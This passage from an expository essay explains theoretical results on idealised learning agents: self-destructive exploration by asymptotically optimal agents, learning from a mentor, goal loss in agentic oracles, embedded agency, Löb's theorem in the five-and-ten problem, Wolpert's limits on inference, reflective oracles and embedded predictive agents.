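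1. Suppose the agent has jumped nine times, without any benefit, and never jumps again.
2. Some other environment in the class is identical up to this point, but in that environment the tenth jump brings the maximum reward for ever.
3. An agent that never makes the tenth jump has the same experiences in both environments. In the second one it falls short of the best possible reward for ever, so it isn't asymptotically optimal.
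4. The agent therefore has to jump a tenth time. The same argument then applies to the eleventh jump, and to every one after that.

The argument implies that the agent, if it survives forever, will carry out every computable plan infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose one of these plans has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent each time. The agent's chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is then at most about 1 in 22,000, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero.

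The theorem's one assumption about the real environment is that the agent can't stay close to the maximum reward for ever. Cohen and colleagues call this No Heaven. If the agent could, it would have nothing better to gain from the imaginary tenth jump. They note that even without this assumption, the result applies to all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time, including Inq. They also prove a similar theorem for a weaker standard, under which the agent only has to be close to optimal on average over time.

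### How bad is the result?

An agent counts as "incapacitated" here if, after some time, it never again meets a recognisable situation in which some plan would have at least a fixed chance of destroying it. This includes a robot locked in a padded cell, and also one that has moved permanently to a place where nothing can harm it. Cohen and colleagues reply that ordinary objects can be dangerous, so an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of what it can do before it lost access to every means of destruction. That seems right, but it is a judgement about our world and not part of the theorem.

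The theorem also gives no bound on how long this takes, so an agent might run for a thousand years before it tries anything fatal. Any machine with a small, constant risk of accident will also break eventually, however carefully it behaves. These agents differ in that they cause their own destruction, because their standard of success requires them to keep testing possibilities that they have every reason to think are false.

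An agent that weighs environments by probability can treat some as too unlikely to matter, but an agent that has to do well in every computable environment can't. AIXI, the ideal agent in Hutter's theory, maximizes expected reward according to its beliefs, and it may stop exploring for good.

Cohen and colleagues give an example with two levers. The first always pays 0.5. The second either starts paying 1 at some unknown step and continues from then on, or never pays. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/4 to the second lever already paying, 1/4 to it starting later and 1/2 to it never paying. Each step's reward counts 10 per cent less than the one before.

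At the start, trying the second lever once and going back to the first if it fails is worth about 0.59 per step on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries the second lever at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward drops to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent should stop trying the second lever. If that lever starts giving rewards at step 150, the agent will never find out. Missing those rewards is usually acceptable when a failed try could be fatal, and not just lose half a point.

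### Learning from a mentor

Researchers have proposed several ways for an agent to explore safely. It can give extra weight to bad outcomes, practise in a simulator, or take only actions it can probably undo. All of these require some knowledge of the dangers in advance. A simulator is safe to learn from only if it includes the real dangers, and an agent can't tell which actions it can undo until it knows something about their effects.

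Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a mentor, who might be a person. Their agent, Mentee, has beliefs about its environment and about how the mentor behaves. At each step, Mentee either defers to the mentor or takes the action that its beliefs favour. The more it expects to learn from deferring, the more likely it is to defer. They proved that if Mentee gives little weight to rewards beyond some fixed distance into the future, it eventually does at least as well as the mentor and its probability of deferring falls to zero. In a simple simulated environment with irreversible outcomes and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

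The mentor has to be safe but doesn't have to be good at the task. A pilot who flies badly but never crashes would be good enough. The guarantee is weaker than the one it replaces, because Mentee may never discover something that works better if the mentor never tries it. The guarantee is also about long-run reward, so it doesn't show that each action Mentee chooses for itself is harmless.

The mentor could instead watch the agent and veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues think this is better if the mentor can recognise the danger in time, because it interferes less with an agent that is otherwise doing well. But a person may avoid a dangerous series of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise it as dangerous if an agent began to carry it out. The veto would then fail, whereas leaving exploration to this person wouldn't lead the agent into the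 danger.

### When the oracle is itself an agent

In the programs that Wang studies, the oracle is an AI system. The calling program is a Turing machine that can toss coins, and it reaches the environment through the AI system. The AI system may read files, run programs and change a database before it replies, and the calling program may see only the reply.

The environment in Wang's model works like one of Moore's boxes, though it may have infinitely many states. The AI system, which Wang calls an agentic oracle, has its own hidden memory. Its reply is random, with probabilities that depend on the request, its memory and the state of the environment. Those probabilities can change when the same request is repeated, because the first request may have changed the memory or the environment. Putting the whole history into each question would restore a fixed oracle, as it did with the lamp, but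 the calling program's record leaves out most of what happened.

A request has two costs, which Wang measures in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes. The orchestration cost is the length of the requests and replies. The agentic cost is the number of tokens the AI system uses internally before it replies, for instance on failed attempts and on checking its work. The program can't work out the agentic cost from the information available to it. A one-line request might lead to a quick lookup or to hours of work, and the bill may not show which of these happened.

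An agentic oracle can still use less computation than one that remembers nothing between calls. Suppose a task has 100 stages, each of which adds 50 tokens of new information, and the right action always depends on everything so far. An oracle without a memory has to read the whole history each time. It reads 50 tokens, then 100, then 150, and so on, for a total of 252,500. An oracle with a memory reads each token once, for a total of 5,000. If revisiting a remembered token takes a tenth as much computation as reading a new one, the second total rises to the equivalent of 29,750 new tokens, which is still much less than the first. Wang's proof uses a task in which no summary of the history is good enough. In many real tasks a short summary would do, and the saving would be smaller.

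The program can also save tokens by choosing the order in which it tries different models. Suppose model A uses 100 tokens and succeeds half the time, while model B uses 600 and succeeds 90 per cent of the time. If a checker can recognise a good answer, trying A first uses 400 tokens on average, and trying B first uses 610. Either way, the chance that at least one succeeds is 95 per cent. Wang proves that the best order is always by tokens used divided by chance of success, with the lowest first. This calculation assumes that a failed attempt does no harm. If A might delete the files that B needs, trying A first is no longer safe.

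### Goal loss over many steps

Goal loss means that an action puts the goal out of reach. To calculate how much this matters, Wang considers a task that needs L successful steps in order. Each call to the AI system completes the current step with probability p, causes goal loss with probability r, or achieves nothing, in which case the program can try again.

A call that achieves nothing only postpones the outcome, so what matters at each step is whether success or goal loss comes first. Success comes first with probability p/(p + r). If p and r are the same at every step, the chance of finishing the task is

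(p/(p + r))ᴸ

and the average number of calls before the task ends, in success or failure, is

(1 − (p/(p + r))ᴸ)/r

If the probabilities vary, the chance of finishing is the product of the fractions for each step. With no risk of goal loss, the program always finishes and needs L/p calls on average.

Here are some examples:

| Steps | Chance of progress per call | Chance of goal loss per call | Chance of finishing | Average calls |
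|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70% | 0 | 100% | 71 |
| 50 | 70% | 0.1% | 93% | 69 |
| 50 | 70% | 1% | 49% | 51 |
| 50 | 35% | 1% | 24% | 76 |
| 500 | 70% | 1% | 0.08% | 100 |

A 1 per cent risk per call ruins about half of all attempts over 50 steps. As the risk goes up, the average number of calls goes down because more attempts end early, so a low average doesn't mean that attempts are succeeding. The fourth row shows that a slower AI system is also more dangerous, because it needs twice as many calls for each step and every call carries the same risk.

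Backups change these numbers a lot. In the third row, if the program detects every goal loss and can restore the environment to its state just before the loss, each loss only wastes a call, and the program always finishes, after 71 calls on average. If it can only go back to the beginning, it still finishes eventually but needs about 103 calls. With no backup, it fails half the time, however large its token budget.

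Some risk remains even if the AI system never wastes a call. If every route to the goal includes at least m actions that each have at least a probability r of making the goal unreachable, no strategy can succeed with probability above (1 − r)ᵐ. For 50 such actions at 1 per cent each, the limit is about 61 per cent.

Wang also shows that, if no step is certain to cause goal loss, a program has some chance of avoiding it for ever exactly when the risks at all the steps add up to a finite number. A constant risk of 1 per cent per step adds up to infinity, so goal loss is certain in the end. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and falls to a quarter of that at the second step, a ninth at the third, a sixteenth at the fourth and so on, the total is about 1.6 per cent, and the program has a 98 per cent chance of never losing the goal. As long as the means of destruction stay within reach of Cohen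 and colleagues' agents, their risk at each step never falls below some fixed level, so it too adds up to infinity.

Wang's results are theorems, not experimental findings, and the percentages in the table are invented. The formulas assume that the chances stay the same from call to call until a step is complete, and that one call's result doesn't affect the next. But a real AI system that has misunderstood a task may repeat the same mistake. The environments are also assumed to be deterministic, so all the randomness in the model comes from the program and the AI system. This assumption fits a folder of files better than a website that other people are using at the same time.

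The definition of goal loss also depends on whether the goal is still possible, which the calling program and the AI system may both be unable to tell. If the environment is a computer with unlimited storage and the goal is for some program on it to stop, deciding whether the goal is possible can be as hard as the halting problem. A caller may therefore keep making requests long after the goal has become impossible.

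## What changes when the agent is part of the oracle?

An oracle machine is separate from its oracle, but an agent in the real world is part of the nature it questions. Its predictions can change what it is trying to predict. Suppose a navigation app forecasts whether a road will jam, and every driver follows its advice. If it forecasts a jam, drivers stay away and the road stays clear. If it forecasts a clear road, they all take that road and it jams.

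We can still treat the road as an oracle on histories. The questions "What happens if the app forecasts a jam?" and "What happens if it forecasts a clear road?" both have fixed answers. The app can know both answers and still have no correct forecast to make. "Will the road jam?" is a different kind of question because its answer depends on the app's next action, and the history function q gives only the environment's response to an action.

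### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difficulty with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pictures. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in any of them.

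Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like her embedded, and they list four ways in which such agents differ from Alexei:

- They have no well-defined channels for input and output.
- They are smaller than their environment.
- They can reason about themselves and improve themselves.
- Their parts are similar to the parts of the environment.

These differences are connected. For example, a world much larger than Emmy may contain a copy of her, which makes it unclear where her output channel ends. Suppose Emmy and her copy each face a button, and both press it. The history function needs an entry for what would have happened if Emmy had waited. The definition of q doesn't determine whether only Emmy waits in this case or the copy waits too because it runs the same program, and the two possibilities may give different entries.

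### An ideal agent on the outside

Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical version of Alexei. It chooses its k-th action by the formula

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here o and r are observations and rewards, m is the last step, and "arg max" picks the action that maximizes the rest of the expression. The final sum covers every program q that would respond to the actions a₁…aₘ with those observations and rewards. Each program has weight 2 to the power −ℓ(q), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The earlier sums average over what the environment might do, and the maxima between them reflect the assumption that AIXI will choose well at every later step.

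Suppose only two programs fit the record so far, one 10 bits long and the other 13. AIXI gives the shorter one eight times as much weight, so its probability is 8/9. If the shorter program gives 1 point for going left and the longer one gives 1 point for going right, the expected reward is 0.89 points for going left and 0.11 for going right.

AIXI considers every computable environment, but no program can carry out its calculation. One obstacle is the halting problem, since some of the environment programs it considers never produce their next observation. None of the environments it considers can therefore contain AIXI itself. If its actual environment contains another AIXI agent, all of its hypotheses are wrong, and its predictions aren't guaranteed to improve.

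Much simpler learners have the same problem. The agent that predicted Moore's four-state box by majority vote had a list of about a million possible tables. If it uses one bit per table to record which ones it has eliminated, it needs about a million bits of memory, whereas the box's state takes only two. If two such learners tried to predict each other, each would be far too big to appear on the other's list.

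### An agent smaller than its world

According to Demski and Garrabrant, Emmy can't store an accurate and detailed model of her whole environment. For example, suppose a world has 1,000 cells that can each be on or off, and an agent's memory takes up 100 of them. The memory has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states and the other 900 cells have 2⁹⁰⁰ arrangements, so at least one memory state has to stand for 2⁸⁰⁰ or more of those arrangements.

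An agent can still contain a complete model of some worlds. If the other 900 cells repeat a simple pattern, a short description is enough. An agent can even contain a full description of its own program, since a program can be written to print its own text. Size rules out a complete model when even the shortest full description of the world is too long to fit in the agent, which is surely true of the real world.

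An agent that is part of its environment poses a serious problem for the usual theory of learning. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of possible environments and rules out those that conflict with its observations. If every environment on Emmy's list is a simplification, enough observations could rule out all of them. She would then have to do something else, such as keep a false model that works well for her purposes. Many of the guarantees for Bayesian agents no longer apply.

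### Taking five instead of ten

Knowing too much about itself can also prevent an agent from evaluating its options. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. If it is certain that it will take the $5, the probability that it takes the $10 is zero. The usual formula for what it should expect after taking the $10 then involves dividing zero by zero, which is undefined.

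Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own program and uses logical proof to choose between $5 and $10. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. The agent gets whichever amount it takes, so it should end up with $10. But if it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5.

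To see why, let P be the statement "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent will find it and take the $5.
2. The agent then gets 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because in formal logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
3. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's system of logic can prove this.
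4. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb applies to exactly this situation. If a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, it can prove P.

The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5. P is true, but only because the agent acts on it, and more searching wouldn't correct the mistake. It comes from how this agent represents "what if", and another representation could avoid it. An agent that could look up both actions in the history function would find 5 under one and 10 under the other. Emmy can't look them up, so she needs another way to work out the result of the action she won't take.

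### A question that no device can answer

The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert found a limit on predicting a world from inside it, and the limit holds however the predictor reasons. In *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008), he considers the set of all possible complete histories of a universe. In each history, a device has a setting, which includes the question someone has asked it, and gives a conclusion, "yes" or "no".

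Under his definition, a device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, it has a setting for asking about that value. In every possible history with that setting, the device's conclusion must be "yes" if the quantity has the value and "no" if it doesn't. The definition covers predicting tomorrow's weather, measuring today's and remembering yesterday's.

In the simplest impossible case, the quantity is the device's own conclusion. We ask the device whether its answer to this question will be "no".

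| The device's answer | Is its answer "no"? | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| yes | It isn't | no |
| no | It is | yes |

The device is wrong either way, so no device can infer its own conclusion. We can turn this into a question about an ordinary object by wiring a lamp to come on when the display reads "no". The device then can't correctly predict whether the lamp will be on. The road in the first example behaves like this lamp.

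A similar argument shows that two devices can't both infer each other's conclusions if any setting of one is possible alongside any setting of the other. Suppose they could. To answer "Is the other's answer yes?", the first device must have a setting at which its conclusion always matches the second's. To answer "Is the other's answer no?", the second must have a setting at which its conclusion is always the opposite of the first's. If both devices are at these settings at once, their conclusions must be both the same and different, which is a contradiction.

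These results assume almost nothing about physics. They hold whether the laws of nature are deterministic or random, computable or not. They hold even if the devices have unlimited memory and speed, and an oracle for the halting problem. Wolpert concluded that, in a limited sense, Pierre-Simon Laplace was wrong to think that someone with enough knowledge of the present could predict the whole future.

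His definition of inference is open to the objection that it is too permissive, since it doesn't require a device to find anything out. A device with no sensors could have one setting that turns a lamp on and displays "yes", and another that turns the lamp off and displays "yes". By the definition, it infers whether the lamp is on, though we would normally say that it controls the lamp. The impossibility results survive this objection, because a device that can't meet this definition can't meet a stricter one that also requires knowledge.

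The definition is also strict, since one error in one possible history counts as failure, and this limits what the results mean. If each of two devices has 100 settings and people choose them independently and at random, the contradictory pair comes up once in 10,000 times. The theorem about two devices is therefore consistent with both being right almost always. It also doesn't rule out a third device that isn't wired to the lamp and predicts it perfectly.

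### Reflective oracles

Wolpert's device has to answer yes or no. The contradiction goes away if we ask about probabilities and allow the answer to be random in one special case. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano used this idea in 2015 to define reflective oracles, which answer questions about machines that can query the same oracle.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give the definition as follows. A query consists of a machine T, an input x and a fraction p between 0 and 1. T can toss coins and query the oracle, and if it stops, it outputs 0 or 1. The query asks roughly whether T outputs 1 on input x with a probability greater than p. The oracle must satisfy two conditions:

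- If T outputs 1 with a probability greater than p, the oracle returns 1.
- If T outputs 0 with a probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle returns 0.

When neither condition applies, the oracle may return either answer or choose at random. This happens only when p is exactly the probability of a 1 if the machine always stops, but over a range of values of p if the machine may run forever. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and never stops with probability 0.2. The oracle must return 1 if p is below 0.3 and 0 if p is above 0.5, but it may return either for any p from 0.3 to 0.5.

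A machine can query the oracle about itself with p = 1/2 and then output the opposite of the answer. If the oracle returns 1 with probability r, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

- If r is less than 1/2, the machine outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always return 1, so r would have to be 1.
- If r is more than 1/2, the machine outputs 0 more than half the time. The oracle must then always return 0, so r would have to be 0.
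- If r is exactly 1/2, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. This is the special case in which the oracle may answer at random, so there is no contradiction.

The oracle's random answers can have unequal probabilities. If the machine queries the oracle about itself with p = 0.3 instead, the oracle has to return 1 with probability 0.7, and the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3. Another machine can find the 0.3 by bisection, because the oracle answers deterministically for every p above or below it.

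The drawback of randomising is that the oracle's answer no longer predicts what the contrary machine will do on a particular run. The navigation app could use the same method by tossing a coin to choose its forecast. The road would then jam half the time, so an announced probability of 50 per cent would be correct, but every individual forecast would still be wrong.

### Is such an oracle possible?

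The first proof that reflective oracles exist didn't show how to construct one, but Leike and colleagues constructed one by trial and error. Their program lists all queries and assigns answers to the first k of them, as probabilities that are multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It runs the machines for k steps to check whether these answers contradict themselves so far. If they don't, it goes on to the next query with finer probabilities. If no extension works, it goes back and changes an earlier answer. The answers eventually settle to those of a reflective oracle, but the program, like Gold's learner, can't detect when this has happened.

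No program can calculate, to a known accuracy, how likely a reflective oracle is to give each answer. If one could, the contrary machine could run that program instead of querying the oracle, and always do the opposite of the likelier answer. Its output would then be certain, so the oracle's answer about it would have to be certain too, but that answer would be wrong because the machine does the opposite.

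A reflective oracle gives definite information about what machines output, but Leike and colleagues proved that no single method can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle. The oracle can give any answer to a query about a machine that never stops, so the answer may not reveal that the machine never stops.

A reflective oracle is a mathematical device, and nature plays no part in its construction. It compares the probabilities of a program's outputs without running the program, whereas an experiment shows how a physical system behaved. Reflective oracles are useful because they show how agents could reason about equally powerful agents without contradiction.

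### Agents that can expect one another

An agent's beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if they give some probability above zero to what the other agents are actually doing. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if agents in a repeated game have such beliefs and play their best responses to them, they eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy.

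It is hard to find a large set of strategies for which this works. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player considers only strategies that cooperate until a chosen round, or until the other player defects, and then always defect. The best response to any mixture of these strategies is also of this kind, so both players' beliefs contain a grain of truth. If we add tit-for-tat to the set, the best response may no longer be in it. Adding that response changes what the other player should do, which may require another addition, and so on.

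Leike and colleagues avoid this by considering every environment that a machine with a reflective oracle can compute. They prove that the set is large enough to contain agents that hold beliefs about the whole set and act on them in the best way. An agent choosing between actions A and B can use the oracle to make its decision:

1. It builds a machine that outputs 1 with probability (V(A) − V(B) + 1)/2, where V is the reward it expects from an action, on a scale from 0 to 1.
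2. It asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2.
3. It chooses A if the answer is 1, and B if the answer is 0.

If A is worth 0.7 and B is worth 0.4, the probability is 0.65 and the agent chooses A. If they are worth the same, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random. The randomness that removes the contradiction doesn't make the agent's choice any worse, because it appears only when both actions are equally good.

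Unlike AIXI agents, these agents can include one another in their hypotheses, but they may still play badly if they don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues give an example with matching pennies, where the first player wins if two coins show the same side and the second wins if they differ. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds, though it could win them all by always playing heads. The second wins the other third and could also win them all by changing its play. Neither changes, because each started out nearly certain that any change would lead to no reward ever again, and neither tests this belief.

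Agents that explore do better. Suppose each agent occasionally picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to the hypothesis's current probability, and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Then, in any computable environment, the agents come as close as we like to a Nash equilibrium. This guarantee holds only in the long run, and exploring may involve actions that the agent can't undo.

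### Predicting one's own actions

Leike and colleagues keep each agent separate from its environment, even though the environment may contain agents just like it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) removes this separation. Its agents have beliefs about possible universes, and each universe assigns probabilities to the agent's actions as well as its observations. After every step, the agent updates its beliefs on both its action and its observation.

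The effect is clearest in a prisoner's dilemma against a similar agent. In their version, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose an agent starts with these probabilities:

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| This agent cooperates | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| This agent defects | 0.1 | 0.4 |

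If the agent cooperates, it rules out the bottom row, and the probability that the other agent cooperates rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so it expects 1.6 points. If it defects, it expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 points, so it cooperates. An agent that doesn't treat its own action as evidence leaves the probability at 0.5 in both cases. It expects 1 point for cooperating and 2 for defecting, so it defects. With these payoffs, the first agent cooperates whenever it thinks the other agent is more than 3/4 likely to make the same choice. Two exact copies of the first agent get 2 points each, while two copies of the second get 1 each.

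Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the world, and causal decision theory recommends the one with the best effects. If the two agents choose in separate rooms, neither choice affects the other, so causal decision theory recommends defecting, which gains a point whatever the other agent does. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential theory partly because it allows more cooperation and partly because it suits current AI models, which predict the next item in a sequence from everything before it. These are good reasons to study such agents, though they don't settle the dispute.

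When the agent is part of the oracle, its question can carry information about the answer. Whatever caused the agent to choose that question may also have caused something else in the world, so the agent may learn something from its choice before it observes any result. An oracle machine learns nothing about its oracle from having asked a particular question.

### What the agent's beliefs must contain

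Meulemans and colleagues measure how much an agent's policy π and its environment ν reveal about each other, under prior beliefs w, by

S = log₂ [w(π, ν) / (w(π) · w(ν))]

In the example, the universe in which both agents cooperate has a probability of 0.4. If the choices were unrelated, its probability would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so S is about 0.68 bits. For a universe in which only one cooperates, S is about −1.32 bits.

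If an agent's predictions give the true universe a probability w, its total prediction error over all time is at most log₂(1/w) bits on average. If both agents in fact cooperate, this limit is 1.32 bits for the agent in the example, compared with 2 bits for an agent with unrelated beliefs about itself and the other agent. The difference is exactly S. But these are upper limits, and Meulemans and colleagues point out that the actual errors can be the same.

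They argue that a preference for simple universes leads to such beliefs. Suppose describing one agent takes 1,000 binary digits. Describing two unrelated agents takes about 2,000, but describing an agent and its copy might take 1,020. If each extra digit halves a universe's probability, the universe with the copy starts out far more probable.

The paper's main convergence result is that if an agent's beliefs give positive probability to the true universe, its predictions about itself and its surroundings become as accurate as we like, with probability one. In repeated games, such agents come close to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent acts optimally given its own beliefs. Those beliefs may still be wrong about the results of actions the agent doesn't take.

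To avoid dividing by zero, Meulemans and colleagues assume that the agent gives every possible history a nonzero probability, which they call a grain of uncertainty. Including one universe where everything happens at random satisfies this condition, but it may give poor guidance. Suppose an agent is 99 per cent sure that it takes the $5 and gets it, and gives the other 1 per cent to a universe where it chooses at random and gets $0 or $5 with equal probability. It could take the $10 only in the random universe, so it expects $2.50 from doing that and about $4.99 from taking the $5. It therefore takes the $5 and never finds out that the $10 was real. The grain of uncertainty alone doesn't prevent this, though a wider range of hypotheses could.

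The true universe contains the agent's own calculations, so the agent needs beliefs that include universes as complicated as itself. Meulemans and colleagues show that reflective oracles can provide these beliefs, and they also introduce an alternative called the reflective universal inductor. This predictor averages over all machines of a certain kind, giving more weight to simpler ones if we choose the weights as AIXI does. The machines can ask an oracle whether the predictor gives the next digit of a sequence a probability above p. The predictor is therefore defined in terms of its own predictions, and Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent version exists.

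The inductor leaves machines that run forever out of its average, whereas a reflective oracle may assign them arbitrary outputs. But all agents that use the inductor must start with the same prior. For each digit of output, a machine must also fix a maximum number of queries before it makes any, so the agents can plan only a limited number of steps ahead, though they can add an estimate of the reward after that. Agents that use reflective oracles can have different priors and plan without a limit. Both constructions are uncomputable.

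### A computation that runs the agent

These ideal agents can represent every computable universe, so they don't have Emmy's problem of being smaller than the world. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) starts from that problem. It models the environment as a computation and the agent as a finite part of it.

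The environment has to be universal (it can run any program) and local (the same rule updates every small part from its surroundings). The Game of Life satisfies both conditions. A cell's state after one step depends on itself and its 8 neighbours, and after two steps on itself and the 24 nearest cells. An agent is a set of cells for input, a set for output and a set for its internal state. The rule that updates the whole grid also runs the agent.

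Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if, over some number of steps, the outside world can affect the agent's internal cells only through its input cells, the agent faces a partially observable environment with infinitely many hidden states. So an embedded agent can have well-defined channels, at least in this kind of world. But the definition counts anything that crosses the boundary as input. If a glider hit the agent and destroyed it, the collision would count as an observation and the wreckage as the agent's next internal state.

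The agent is now like one of Moore's boxes. With 20 internal on-off cells, it has about a million internal states. If its input stays constant, it must start repeating itself within that many steps, however long the world's own patterns are. Lewandowski and colleagues ask what such an agent should do with its limited capacity, and they propose that it should seek what they call interactivity:

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past)

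K is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's inputs and outputs over the next T steps. In the second term, the program also gets the agent's past behaviour. Interactivity is high when the agent's future is complicated but its past makes it easy to predict. Here are some examples for an agent with constant input or random input over the next 1,000 steps:

| Behaviour | K(future) | K(future given past) | Interactivity |
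|---|---|---|---|
| Constant input, always outputs 0 | A few bits | A few bits | About 0 |
| Copies random digits as they arrive | About 1,000 bits | About 1,000 bits | About 0 |
| Constant input, repeats a stored random string of 1,000 digits | About 1,000 bits | A few bits | About 1,000 bits |

The main theorems are that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity, that greater capacity allows greater interactivity, and that an agent seeking interactivity does worse if it stops learning. The last result depends heavily on the definitions. For these finite agents, "learning" means any change in the internal state, so the agent that recites a stored string counts as learning because its state changes as it keeps track of its place. It gets a high score without adapting to anything. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an agent with some other goal, such as finding food, has to keep learning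 forever.

K is uncomputable in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues use prediction error instead in their experiment. They use two copies of a predictor to predict the agent's next actions, one frozen and one that keeps learning. The agent's score is the frozen copy's error minus the learning copy's error. An agent whose predictor never changes always scores zero.

In the experiment, each action was a list of 1,000 numbers. The agent observed only its own previous action and planned 10 steps ahead. Lewandowski and colleagues compared two kinds of neural network for choosing actions, with up to four layers. Standard nonlinear networks soon stopped producing predictable patterns, and their scores collapsed. Networks with only linear layers kept their scores up by producing waves that changed over time. Adding layers raised these scores a lot, while widening them helped only slightly.

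The difference may come partly from the training method. Planning 10 steps ahead with four layers is like training a network 40 layers deep, which Lewandowski and colleagues note can be unstable. The experiment also has no outside environment, so it tests whether networks can keep changing in a predictable way, not how well a small agent copes with a larger world.
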